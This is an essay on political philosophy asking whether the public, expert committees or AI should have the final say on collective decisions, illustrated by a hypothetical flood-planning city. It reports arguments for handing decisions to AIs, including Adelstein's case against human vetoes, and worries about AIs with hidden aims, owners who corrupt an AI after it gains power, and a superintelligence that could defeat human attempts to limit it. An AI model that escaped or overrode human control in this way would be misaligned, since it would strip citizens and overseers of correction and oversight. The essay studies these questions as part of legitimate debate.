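# Who should have the final say when AI advises on collective decisions: the public, expert committees or the AI

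## What it means to advise, to decide and to have the final say

A collective decision is a choice that binds a whole group, including the members who opposed it. Laws, city budgets and interest rates are examples. The people who make such choices have long relied on advisers, and some of the advice now comes from artificial intelligence (AI), which can search many policy options, forecast what each would do and recommend one. Whoever has the final say has the authority to adopt, change or reject a proposal after all the advice has come in.

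An advisory AI finds, compares or recommends options but has no authority to adopt one. An AI decision-maker produces output that takes effect without a person having to adopt it. Governments already use AI widely, though more to run services than to make policy. The OECD (2025) reviewed 200 government uses of AI, including systems that anticipate natural disasters and platforms that group citizens' opinions. According to CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*, the reviewers found AI mainly in public services, justice and civic participation and less in policy evaluation, and many of the projects were still pilots.

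Several researchers want AI to remain an adviser. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, argues that AI should complement policymakers' judgement, not replace it. This leaves open who should have the final say, since the "policymakers" could be voters, ministers or a board of engineers.

### The steps of a decision

For example, a coastal city might have to decide how much to spend on flood protection. The possible plans combine sea walls, pumps, restored marshes and the purchase of houses in the lowest streets, in different amounts and places. An AI compares 400 of these plans and shortlists five. Someone then has to choose one, which everyone in the city will pay for, though it may not protect all of them.

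The city is imaginary, but Louisiana has done something similar. RAND's *Planning Tool to Support Louisiana's Decisionmaking on Coastal Protection and Restoration* describes how predictive models estimated the effects of a large set of protection and restoration projects under two scenarios, one moderate and one less optimistic. A planning tool then selected the groups of projects that would do most to reduce flood damage and build land. *Planning Tool Methods and Results* (Wilson, Panis and colleagues, 2023) traces the tool to the state's 2012 coastal plan. According to an American Geophysical Union conference abstract, planners used the tool to inform talks among groups that were often at odds, not to find a single best strategy, and the legislature passed the plan unanimously. One case can't show that the tool produced the agreement, but it shows that a state can automate much of the comparison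 and still leave the choice to elected officials.

The city goes through eight steps between the first wet cellar and the finished wall. It states the problem, sets goals, finds options, forecasts their effects, weighs the values at stake, chooses, carries out the choice and reviews the result. Governments often divide the process more coarsely. *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, from the Greater London Authority, lists the British Treasury's stages as rationale, objectives, appraisal, monitoring, evaluation and feedback. Appraisal includes comparing options, forecasting their effects and much of the weighing of values. Keeping the eight steps separate is useful because an AI may be very good at one step and have no claim to another.

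AI can contribute at every step. For stating the problem, Pérez-Ortiz gives the example of the Australian state of Victoria, where a program that monitored symptoms across hospitals allowed policymakers to identify six separate public health issues within four months. Setting goals is harder, because an AI can summarise what residents want, but this does not establish what the city ought to aim for. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that there is no established science for choosing which goal a society should optimise, and that some researchers doubt whether optimisation should be applied to societies at all.

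AI's clearest advantage is in finding options and forecasting their effects, partly because few councillors will read 400 plans. Pérez-Ortiz cites research in which skilled human forecasters became 23% more accurate with the help of a language model (an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text), along with other work that suggests more modest expectations. In a survey of simulation tools, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) notes that they also let planners discard some policies early. It warns that simulations should support decision-makers and never replace them. These points are in slight tension, because decision-makers may never discuss a policy that planners discarded early.

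An AI can also weigh and choose, in the sense that it can apply a set of weights and rank the plans, but it needs a source for those weights. Once the city has chosen, software can handle routine parts of the work and compare actual costs and water levels with the forecasts.

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, divide policymaking differently, into collecting, interpreting and synthesising information, and drafting policies. They see a use for language models in all four functions, which do not include choosing a policy. They want a named person to answer for each decision to which a model contributes. They also assume that none of the four functions is neutral. An adviser who only collects and summarises information still influences what the deciders notice.

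### Questions of fact and questions of value

Nobody knows exactly how high the water will rise by 2060, but that is a question of fact, and better models bring forecasters closer to the answer. They do not settle whose district the city should protect first, because that is a question of value.

Suppose that one plan prevents $30 million of damage a year and protects 4,000 residents of a harbour district with expensive houses. Another costs the same, prevents $20 million of damage a year and protects 9,000 residents of a poorer district. Even if every forecast is correct, the council still does not know which plan to build.

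To rank the two plans, an AI needs an objective function, a formula that turns the forecast effects of each plan into a score. A simple one would be

score = *a* × (damage prevented, in millions of dollars) + *b* × (residents protected, in thousands).

The harbour plan scores 30*a* + 4*b* and the other plan 20*a* + 9*b*. The harbour plan scores higher if 10*a* is greater than 5*b*, which means *b* is less than 2*a*. The ranking therefore flips when protecting a thousand residents counts for as much as preventing $2 million of damage a year. The AI can calculate that point precisely, but someone has to judge whether protecting a thousand residents should count for more or less than that. Whoever sets *a* and *b* has made that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

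Real tools contain choices of this kind. Louisiana's planning tool measured flood risk by expected annual damage. If planners count damage in money without any correction, a street of expensive houses counts for more than a street of cheap ones with the same number of residents. Planners also have to make value judgments when the facts are uncertain. A city that builds for the worst forecast pays more now to reduce its risk later, and a model of the sea cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

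The UK government formally separates the two kinds of question. Its *Green Book* (2026), which is guidance on assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different options, explains how officials should advise the people who set objectives and make policy decisions, but does neither itself. This separation has a drawback, however. HM Treasury observed in its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) that business cases typically focus on the best way to undertake a project rather than on the right project to improve growth in an area. Similarly, a city that asks an AI for the best of 400 flood plans has already decided to buy flood protection rather than a new hospital.

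### From advice to decision

"Decision support" and "decision-maker" are the two ends of a scale, though people often speak as if a system had to be one or the other. The forms in between differ in what people have to do before a plan takes effect.

| Form | What the AI does in the flood city | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Scores all 400 plans | Read the scores and pick a plan |
| Shortlist | Passes on five plans | Pick one of the five, or ask for the others |
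| Single recommendation | Names one plan | Adopt it or refuse it |
| Default | Names one plan, which takes effect after 60 days | Nothing, unless they want to stop or change it |
| Veto | Blocks every plan that fails a safety standard | Choose among the rest |
| Delegated mandate | Chooses and revises plans within a set budget and goal | Set the mandate, amend it or withdraw it |

Whether the AI makes a single recommendation or sets a default, it names one plan and the council can refuse it. But if the council is too divided or busy to act, a default gives the city the AI's plan, while a recommendation leaves it with no plan. A shortlist leaves the vote entirely to the council but removes 395 plans from view, which gives the AI a power over the agenda that can matter as much as the vote itself.

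The veto fits the scale less neatly, because an AI with a veto can stop plans but cannot adopt one. With a delegated mandate, the AI has the final say over everything inside the mandate, while the council keeps its say over the mandate itself. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) offer useful terms for such arrangements, although they discuss transferring power to the public from a company or government that decides alone. Their levels rise from processes that only inform the authority, through decisions that stand unless the authority amends or vetoes them, to binding decisions. At the top level, the public also controls when and how such processes take place. They define a "scope of authority" as the powers a body receives and the domain in which it may use them, and note that a binding power can have a time limit. A city could likewise give an AI control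 of the flood budget for two years.

Other scales describe the human's role. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading AI agents by risk, the user's role ranges from operator, who directs every action, to collaborator, to consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences, to approver, whom it involves only in specified risky situations. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, borrows three terms from the debate on military drones and applies them to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, the software selects people for an audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, it sorts the data constantly and issues recommendations or even summonses, which officials can override. With the human out of the loop, the software does everything. Danaher adds that a person in or on the loop may struggle to second-guess a system whose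 reasoning is too complex for people to follow, so the scale shows who holds authority but not how well they can use it.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can combine a high degree of automation with a high degree of human control. He therefore objects to one-dimensional scales. The best known, a ten-level list by Sheridan and Verplank from 1978, suggests that more automation must mean less human control. His objection also applies to the flood city, where the AI could do all of the forecasting and ranking while the council changes the weights, reruns the comparison and brings back any plan it likes. The table above therefore grades authority rather than the share of the work that the AI does.

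### Decisions about one person and decisions for everyone

Much of the debate about automated government concerns decisions about individuals, such as whether a particular applicant receives a benefit. The law usually sets out who qualifies, so an official can get the case wrong, and the applicant can ask for reasons and appeal. A flood plan applies to many people at once, and no statute contains the right answer. Residents who dislike it mostly have to object through politics. Legal limits on automated decisions tend to protect the individual applicant, so they are poorly suited to a flood plan.

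Still, a large number of individual decisions can amount to a collective one. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, give the example of a program that refuses a benefit to anyone who has been out of work for more than six consecutive months. The rule looks neutral, but it may disadvantage women who take maternity leave. An official could once have made an exception, but the discretion now lies with whoever writes the rule, and that person settles thousands of claims at once. This can happen without anyone in the benefit office voting on the rule or thinking of it as policy.

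### Three candidates for the final say

Legitimacy is the right of a decision-maker to decide for others. It matters because collective decisions involve force. A city that takes a family's house to make room for a sea wall, for example, has to show that it had the right to do so. Danaher distinguishes three views of where this right comes from. Pure instrumentalists think it depends on results, so the best arrangement is the one that keeps the city dry at a reasonable cost. Pure proceduralists think it depends on the process, for instance on whether residents could understand it and take part. Danaher prefers a mixture of the two. *Perceived* legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide, and a decision-maker can have the right without the belief, or the belief without the right. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, suggests more radically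 that standards designed for human rulers may not apply to algorithms, which do not seem to owe the public what human rulers owe it.

The public can have the final say through a referendum, an elected council or an assembly of residents chosen by lot. In the flood city, the council receives the five plans and holds hearings. It may ask why plan 212 was not on the list, give the poorer district priority, or reject all five plans. Voters who dislike the result can remove the councillors at the next election.

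An expert committee is a small group of people chosen for their knowledge, and it may advise or decide. Suppose the city gives the decision to seven engineers, economists and climate scientists. They examine the forecasts behind the shortlist, commission their own if they are not satisfied, and adopt a plan that the council cannot overturn without changing the committee's powers. Residents can question the members by name but cannot vote them out. Technocracy is government in which experts decide matters that voters or their representatives would otherwise decide. Central banks are the usual example on a limited scale.

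In the third arrangement, the AI picks one of the five plans and the city's systems start to issue the contracts. This is algocracy, or rule by algorithms, in the strict sense that software makes binding public decisions. Danaher uses the word more broadly, for any system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do in government, even if people supervise it. People still selected the data, wrote the objective function and decided that the AI should decide. But no person considers and adopts the chosen plan, and a resident who wants to know who is responsible may have to choose between the council, the agency that runs the system and the company that built it.

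Epistocracy is rule by those most likely to decide correctly. This reason for giving someone power can favour different rulers. Danaher follows the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen in holding that the favoured group need not be a permanent elite. It may be better placed to make only a few decisions for a short time, as a flood committee might be. People could also prefer an AI if they think it most likely to decide correctly.

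People who propose an expert committee may want it to replace the voters or to replace the AI, and these are different proposals. Replacing the voters takes a decision away from the public, so supporters have to show that the experts' knowledge justifies the loss of control. Those who want to replace the AI assume that the public will hand over the decision anyway, and are only choosing who should receive it. Evidence that engineers understand floods better than voters do is relevant to the first proposal, but it doesn't show whether they understand floods better than the software does. A serious error in the AI's forecasts would be a reason to keep the decision from the AI, but hardly a reason to take it from the council. The committee could also remain an adviser, checking the AI's forecasts and passing the five plans to the council with its comments, and elected people would then keep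 the final say.

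## The argument that whoever judges best should decide

The argument for epistocracy, whether the ruler is to be a person or an AI, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some collective decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. Some judges find the better decisions more often than other judges do.
3. People have a right to competent decisions when a government uses force to carry them out.
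4. Therefore the judge who most often finds the better decisions should have the final say.

Most people accept the first two premises in practice. A resident who calls the harbour plan a mistake assumes another plan would have been better, and a council that consults an engineer assumes engineers know more about sea walls. The philosopher David Estlund rejects the conclusion, but in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) he grants that if some political outcomes are better than others, some citizens must be better at promoting them.

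A right to competent decisions protects people from bad judges, but it does not establish that the best judge should decide, because several judges may be competent. Defenders of epistocracy usually add that superior knowledge entitles people to rule, and much of the dispute is about this step. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets it out as a separate premise: if political questions have true answers, those who know the answers should rule.

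### Brennan's case against incompetent voters

For human voters, Jason Brennan makes the argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) by analogy with criminal trials. He imagines a jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan holds that even if these defendants are guilty, the state has no right to punish them, because the jurors exposed them to a serious risk without taking proper care. He compares the jurors to a doctor who prescribes whatever drug a witchdoctor reads in a bowl of alphabet soup. The doctor wrongs the patient even if the drug turns out to be the right one.

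He derives the competence principle from these cases. It holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way. The principle applies to each decision separately, so a jury's good record in other trials does not excuse a careless verdict.

Governments, like juries, impose momentous decisions on people who cannot walk away from them, and in a democracy the voters choose who governs. Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to competent voters, just as defendants have a right to competent jurors. He doubts that voters will become competent on their own, since a single vote almost never changes a result and studying the issues takes time. As a remedy, he discusses an exam, similar to a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. He claims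 only that this would be less unjust than giving every adult a vote.

It is unclear whether an AI would satisfy this principle, because a "competent" decision can be understood in two ways. If it is one made by a reliable method, an AI with a long record of good results might qualify where a poorly informed council would not. If it also requires reasons that other people can examine, an AI whose workings nobody understands would have difficulty qualifying. Brennan wrote about human decision-makers and did not have to choose between the two readings.

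### An AI technocracy with human goals

The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) asks in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* what would follow if an AI did have such a record. He starts from the premise that the first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental moral values, which then serve as the standard for judging policies. His second premise is that governments should implement the policies that best meet that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and economics. If all three premises hold, AI should have the power to make policy in those areas.

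Sætra assumes the third premise for the sake of argument. He did not think the AI of 2020 could run a technocracy, and he considers his paper void until some AI can. His modest examples include the AI Economist, which designed taxes for a simulated economy and improved both productivity and equality, and WeBuildAI, in which participants helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food. The food service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer.

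To keep technical details out of the way, he imagines a "magical decision box". A society finds a box that takes in goals and constraints and returns policies. Rigorous tests show that its policies beat those of human experts, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He then considers five objections to using it:

- **People need politics.** Some readers of Aristotle think that people can flourish only if they take part in government. Sætra replies that Aristotle also praised the philosopher's withdrawn life, and that most citizens take little part in politics today.
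- **Legitimacy depends on participation.** He answers that people could still debate which values should guide society, and that more of them might join in if politics consisted of such questions and left out the technical detail.
- **Machines are not moral agents.** If this ruled them out of every decision that affects people's wellbeing, he argues, it would also rule out assisted braking in cars. He adds that a machine without morals cannot become corrupt either.
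- **Nobody can follow the reasoning.** Politicians do not fully understand their economists, and Sætra thinks that people can judge a policy by its results.
- **Nobody is responsible.** He would hold the producers of the system accountable, or a human council that supervises it.

The reply about opaque reasoning is the most contested. Danaher, whom Sætra cites, objects that a fault in present governments does not justify accepting a worse one of the same kind. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* partly supports Sætra, since it holds that the wrong occurs when opacity causes rulers to violate the public's rights or their own obligations to the public. But judging by results also has a practical limit, because a flood plan, for example, may take thirty years to show them, and by then the city has spent the money.

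Sætra attaches conditions to his defence. People must be able to monitor the system for bias and other unintended effects, and they need a backup in case it fails or they want to use it less. He points out that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour. Above all, people must keep control of society's fundamental goals through a democratic process, so his technocracy resembles a delegated mandate.

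But an AI cannot act on a goal such as fair flood protection until someone has set the weights in its objective function. If people set every weight, they have to do much of the work they meant to delegate, and if the AI sets them, it makes value judgements that Sætra reserves for people. He concedes that technical questions are political too, which is why he calls the arrangement a technocracy. In a later account of his work from the University of Oslo, he says that people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of democracy.

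### Handing over the goals as well

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), goes much further. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including decisions about what is worth pursuing. Morally reflective AIs, in his sense, would examine moral arguments and change their values when the arguments were good enough. He wrote the essay in June 2026 as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation.

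He gives three reasons for expecting such AIs to decide better than people. Their makers can aim for compassion and honesty, whereas evolution had no such aim. The AIs could become far more intelligent than any human. They could also act quickly enough to deal with technological change that outpaces human institutions. He adds that nearly every past society committed moral atrocities without recognising them, so it would be surprising if ours were the exception.

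This last point explains why he is not satisfied with AI as an adviser. He thinks the errors that survive good advice will be the ones people least want to correct. He gives the suffering of wild animals as an example, and expects most people to shrug if a superintelligent AI told them that it mattered enormously. He also compares a human veto over a wiser AI to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But the rules of chess define winning, and the result of the game shows who was right. If the council and the AI disagree about whether to protect property or people, they disagree about the goal itself, and the AI's skill at reaching a given goal doesn't settle which goal is right.

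Adelstein does not want to hand over power yet, and sets six conditions for doing so. People need strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, are good at moral philosophy and will not make their present values permanent. The AIs must also have stable preferences, enough intelligence for the decisions in question and a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. He then wants a period in which people make the big decisions in consultation with AI. He considers Claude, Anthropic's model, too incoherent to be president, but suspects that he would otherwise prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

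The condition about hidden aims is the hardest to check. Adelstein expects researchers to learn fairly soon after the arrival of advanced AI whether they have solved alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the values their makers intend. One of his reasons is that a superintelligent AI with the wrong values might kill or disempower everyone, so human survival in the far future would be evidence that it had the right ones. That evidence would come too late for people who must decide beforehand. Good behaviour by today's system also does not guarantee good behaviour by its successors. A reader who replied to the essay on Forethought's newsletter shared its general outlook but doubted that anyone could verify alignment robustly and permanently.

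If the handover comes early, Adelstein would make it reversible through a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, that lets people take power back. In a Forethought podcast, he and Fin Moorhouse also discussed the opposite policy, in which people tie themselves "to the mast" by giving up that option. He argues that human control is not obviously the safer starting point, because people have locked in harmful institutions too. But people who hold power can still hand it to an AI later, whereas people who have given it up depend on the AI, or whoever controls it, to obey the law requiring its return.

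Reversibility is also hard to reconcile with his case against the veto. If people would reject the AI's most important advice because they dislike it, they could use the constitutional process to dismiss the AI for the same reason. If the process works, they still have a veto over the whole arrangement, and he has to accept the errors he wanted to prevent.

Another reader worried that companies or states could capture an AI, because they can rewrite it in a way that they cannot rewrite a person. Adelstein replied that an AI under their control would presumably not be virtuous, so his conditions would exclude it. The reader answered that an owner could build a virtuous AI, wait until it had power and then change it. The essay proposes requiring agreement between the leading models of several companies as a safeguard. How much protection this gives depends on how independent the models are,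 a question that also arises for groups of people.

### Groups, copies and the jury theorem

Even if one judge is better than everyone else, letting that judge decide alone may be a mistake. Estlund takes this point from Aristotle and illustrates it with a college entrance test. The best candidate would score higher by working with the next few best, even though adding them lowers the group's average ability. He also notes that this doesn't rule out letting the wise listen to everyone's arguments and then vote among themselves.

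The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how a group can outperform its members by voting alone. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number of voters, *n*, each pick the correct answer with probability *p*. They vote for the answer they believe to be correct, and their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

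*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. As the group grows, *P* approaches 100% if *p* is above one half and zero if *p* is below one half.

If five experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right about 84% of the time (30.9% with exactly three right, 36.0% with four and 16.8% with all five). They would therefore outperform an AI that is right 80% of the time, although the AI is better than each of them. A majority of three such experts would be right only 78% of the time.

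| Voters | How they judge | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Independently, each right 70% of the time | 84% |
| 101 | Independently, each right 55% of the time | 84% |
| 1,001 | Independently, each right 55% of the time | More than 99% |
| 1,001 | Independently, each right 45% of the time | Less than 1% |
| 1,001 | All follow one adviser who is right 80% of the time | 80% |

The last row matters most for AI advice. When all 1,001 voters follow the adviser, each is right 80% of the time instead of 55%, but the group is right less often than before because all 1,001 votes now depend on a single judgement. Partial reliance also makes the group less accurate. If 101 voters follow the adviser and the other 900 judge independently, the majority is right about 87% of the time. If 201 follow, the figure falls to about 80%, since the remaining voters can hardly ever outvote them when the adviser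 is wrong.

Real voters are not independent, because they read the same news and listen to the same politicians. Brennan notes that most democratic theorists now doubt that such mathematical models apply to real democracies, so he does not accept them as a defence of ignorant voters. The same doubt applies to experts who trained at the same schools and to AI models that learned from much the same data. Five AI models that agree may provide hardly more than one independent judgement. In Condorcet's model, all voters also want the right answer, whereas formal models of delegation to officials allow experts to have their own interests.

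*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, published by Lu Hong and Scott Page in 2004, makes a different argument for groups. Its theorem is about searching rather than voting. If the problem is to find the best flood plan, one solver improves a starting plan until stuck, and the next continues from there. Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best plan alone, but that any plan short of the best can be improved by at least one solver. They also assume that one solver is the best on average. They then draw a very large pool of solvers and compare a group of its top performers with a group chosen from it at random.

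In a large enough pool, the top performers are all copies of the best solver, so they all get stuck at the same plans. A large enough random group contains, for each of these plans, someone who can improve it, so the group reaches the best plan even when the top performers don't. People often summarise this result as "diversity trumps ability".

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and this summary in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem is false as stated and that a corrected version follows almost immediately from its assumptions. She argued that the accompanying simulations illustrate the already known usefulness of randomness in computer searches and provide no evidence about diverse groups of people.

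Her criticism removes most of the theorem's value as an argument for democracy. Copies of one solver still all get stuck in the same place, so asking the same AI a thousand times is a poor substitute for asking a thousand advisers. But this doesn't show that a thousand residents would do better, because a single AI system might try many different search methods, and residents who know nothing about drainage may have no improvement to offer. Hong and Page's solvers also all agree on which plans are better, but people in a flooded city may not.

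### AI and human forecasters

Researchers can test directly who judges better at forecasting by comparing the probabilities forecasters state with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

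In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, still led the best language model on ForecastBench, a public comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, they scored 0.081 and the model scored 0.101, where lower is better. Extending the trend, the institute expected the models to draw level in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Dan Schwarz, the chief executive of the forecasting company FutureSearch, is more confident. He says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI forecasting has crossed a meaningful threshold. His company has an interest in that conclusion, so the public comparison is better evidence. The human lead was already small in 2025, and it would be unwise to base the case for human control on that lead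 lasting.

Policy forecasts, however, are harder to score than these questions. The city can observe the damage behind the wall it builds, but not what would have happened under the other 399 plans. An AI could therefore have an excellent record of predicting elections and prices while nobody knows how well it compares policies. The same interview covers the danger of correlated failures, which would matter if many cities used the same forecaster, and why prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, did not lead to wiser political decisions.

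### Finding the better judge of values

Later events may show whether a flood forecast was right, but they cannot show whether the council protected the right district first. Testing moral judgement therefore requires some other standard, and choosing that standard already involves taking a position on the moral question.

Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and building philosophy benchmarks. But his own examples show how much philosophers disagree. According to totalism, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. Under critical-level theories, adding a happy life is an improvement only if its welfare exceeds a certain level. Adelstein thinks the best possible world under totalism could be actively bad under a critical-level theory. An examiner who accepts one theory would fail an AI that argues for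 the other, however well it reasons.

If there are no moral facts, he would have the AI act as a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. Somebody would then have to determine what people would think under conditions that have never occurred. On the Forethought podcast, Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed a related worry, that people may be unable to recognise philosophy better than their own. They considered having AIs design the tests, or training AIs in different ways to see whether they converge. Moorhouse doubted that AIs could evaluate themselves well enough. Agreement between the AIs would be stronger evidence if they had learned from different sources, because the jury theorem relies on independent judgments.

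Testing motives is a separate problem, which philosophers first discussed about human voters. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that political competence includes the motivation to vote morally, which no exam can test. A candidate can learn what a decent person would answer, and so can an AI, whose developers may have trained it on such answers.

Estlund developed a further objection in response to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. He accepts that education helps people govern wisely, but argues that educated people may also differ from others in ways that damage their judgement. For example, if the people who sought education were more racist than the rest, even after receiving it, their racism could cancel the benefit. Controlling for race, sex and income does not remove the worry, because there may be biases that nobody has thought to measure. Similarly,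 an AI that excels in every available test could have a defect that its training produced and the tests missed.

### From knowledge to authority

Even if the city overcomes all these problems and correctly identifies the better judge, Estlund denies that this judge may rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he grants that an expert may be right but asks, "what makes you boss?" A nutritionist who knows which diet would be good for you may not force you to eat it. He argues that if being right were enough, Catholics would have the right to rule everyone else if Catholicism were true, and that if they were powerful enough, only they would have to be convinced of it.

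Estlund accepts some authority, but he thinks that a claim to rule must be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including people who are mistaken, though not to the crazy or vicious. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so he doubts that any group's claim to superior political wisdom could meet this standard. To object to rule by the educated, he only has to show that a reasonable person could suspect them of hidden biases, not that those biases exist.

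Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people too. He argued that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff stops the majority from interfering with consumers, and he found it more arrogant to give orders without knowing better than to give them because one knows better. Estlund answered in *On Bosses* (2006) that some people can legitimately have power over others, but not because they know best. "Because I know best" still seemed to Caplan a better justification for power than "because there are more of us", and he suspected, in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that Estlund's standard came close to assuming that democracy is right.

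Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections would rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. This argument has some force, because reasonable people also object to majority rule, and a standard that no government can meet gives no reason to prefer one government to another. Estlund needs to explain why doubts about people's wisdom count against experts but not against voters. A natural answer is that equal votes do not rank anyone above anyone else, so nobody has to accept that others are wiser.

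Brennan avoids the question of who deserves to rule. Under his competence principle, incompetent people have no right to rule, but experts do not gain one. He accepts Estlund's requirement of general acceptability and admits that a voter exam would probably violate it, since reasonable people disagree about where competence begins. But he considers universal suffrage a greater injustice because it violates the competence principle.

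This reply is less useful to supporters of AI rule than to supporters of a voter exam. It could show that a badly informed council should not choose the flood plan, but a council that has studied good forecasts, perhaps with an AI's help, may be competent enough to choose. An advisory AI can therefore weaken the case for an AI decision-maker. Supporters of AI rule would have to show either that people stay incompetent even with the best advice, as Adelstein expects on moral questions, or that the most competent judge has a right to rule over merely competent ones. Estlund rejects the second claim, and Brennan's argument does not establish it.

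## The arguments that people should decide for themselves

Even if the city knew that the AI would choose a better flood plan than the council, many residents would object to letting it choose, because they care who decides as well as what the decision is. Philosophers have defended this objection in at least seven ways. Some of their arguments apply only to a very powerful AI, while others also count against independent expert committees, or against a council that adopts every AI recommendation without understanding it.

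### An equal say

Influence is never equal in practice, because somebody has to hold office. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, accept this, but they point out that democratic procedures make every use of state power ultimately subject to a process in which each citizen has an equal right to take part. The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny also base democracy on equality. Christiano values it because it treats people as equals, and Kolodny because it gives them an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. Against AI rule, the argument goes as follows:

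1. It is wrong to subject people to a superior, even one who rules well.
2. People avoid this only if each of them has an equal say over how the state uses its power.
3. An AI with the final say would take that say away from them.
4. Therefore an AI should not have the final say.

An AI may not be a superior in the relevant sense. A nobleman expects his neighbours to bow and leaves his privileges to his children, but an AI that picks a flood plan does neither, and it places no resident above another. It might even treat people more equally than politicians do. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that designs laws using data from the whole population. Landru could give every citizen's views equal weight.

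This reply weakens the first premise more than the second. A census counts everyone equally too, but being counted doesn't give anyone a say in government. The AI also has owners who can retrain it, and they would be superiors in the ordinary sense. Danaher considers the suggestion that the real threat comes from the programmers but is not reassured by it, since giving them political authority would also be objectionable.

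In one respect, the argument from equality is stronger against an expert committee than against an AI, because giving seven engineers the final say ranks some people above their neighbours. The argument does not rule out advice, even if the council relies on it heavily, since every resident keeps an equal vote. It is also compatible with residents delegating power to a committee or an AI, if they all have an equal voice in granting and withdrawing it.

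### Freedom from a kind master

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Most researchers who worry about this prospect ask how to make the computers friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which says that one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves understand them. Sparrow's argument has two premises:

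1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. A superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking, would have that power even if it never used it.
3. Therefore people would not be free under such an AI, however kind it was.

Sparrow agrees that a friendly AI could be a useful tool if it acted only as an executive, asking people what they want and then carrying it out. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if people who remain unconvinced can stop it, and writers on superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligent AI could defeat any attempt to limit it. He also doubts that designers could make an AI incapable of wanting to harm anyone, and fears that an AI with a fixed idea of human interests would sooner or later disagree with people about what those interests are. He concedes that a ruler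 guaranteed never to want to do harm stretches the republican idea of freedom to its limits.

The second premise is easier to resist when the AI is less powerful. A flood program that the council can switch off doesn't dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, but the people who control it might. *Digital Domination and the Promise of Radical Republicanism* describes how people or firms that use automated profiling unchecked can dominate individuals, for instance when a property website excludes whole neighbourhoods. A company that could change the flood program's weights without asking the council would have a similar power over the city.

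Sparrow's argument concerns what an AI is able to do, whatever its official role, so it could apply to a superintelligent AI that only gives advice on paper. It does not exclude an expert committee whose decisions citizens can effectively contest. People could also delegate decisions to an AI without losing their freedom, as long as they could actually take the power back. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, but says they should regard this as a threat and not a promise.

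### Reasons that the public can examine

Danaher's argument from opacity needs no superintelligence. He distinguishes it from the more familiar worry that governments collect data in secret. His concern is that people may be unable to understand how a system reaches its results, even if they know that it exists and approve of its purpose:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
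2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

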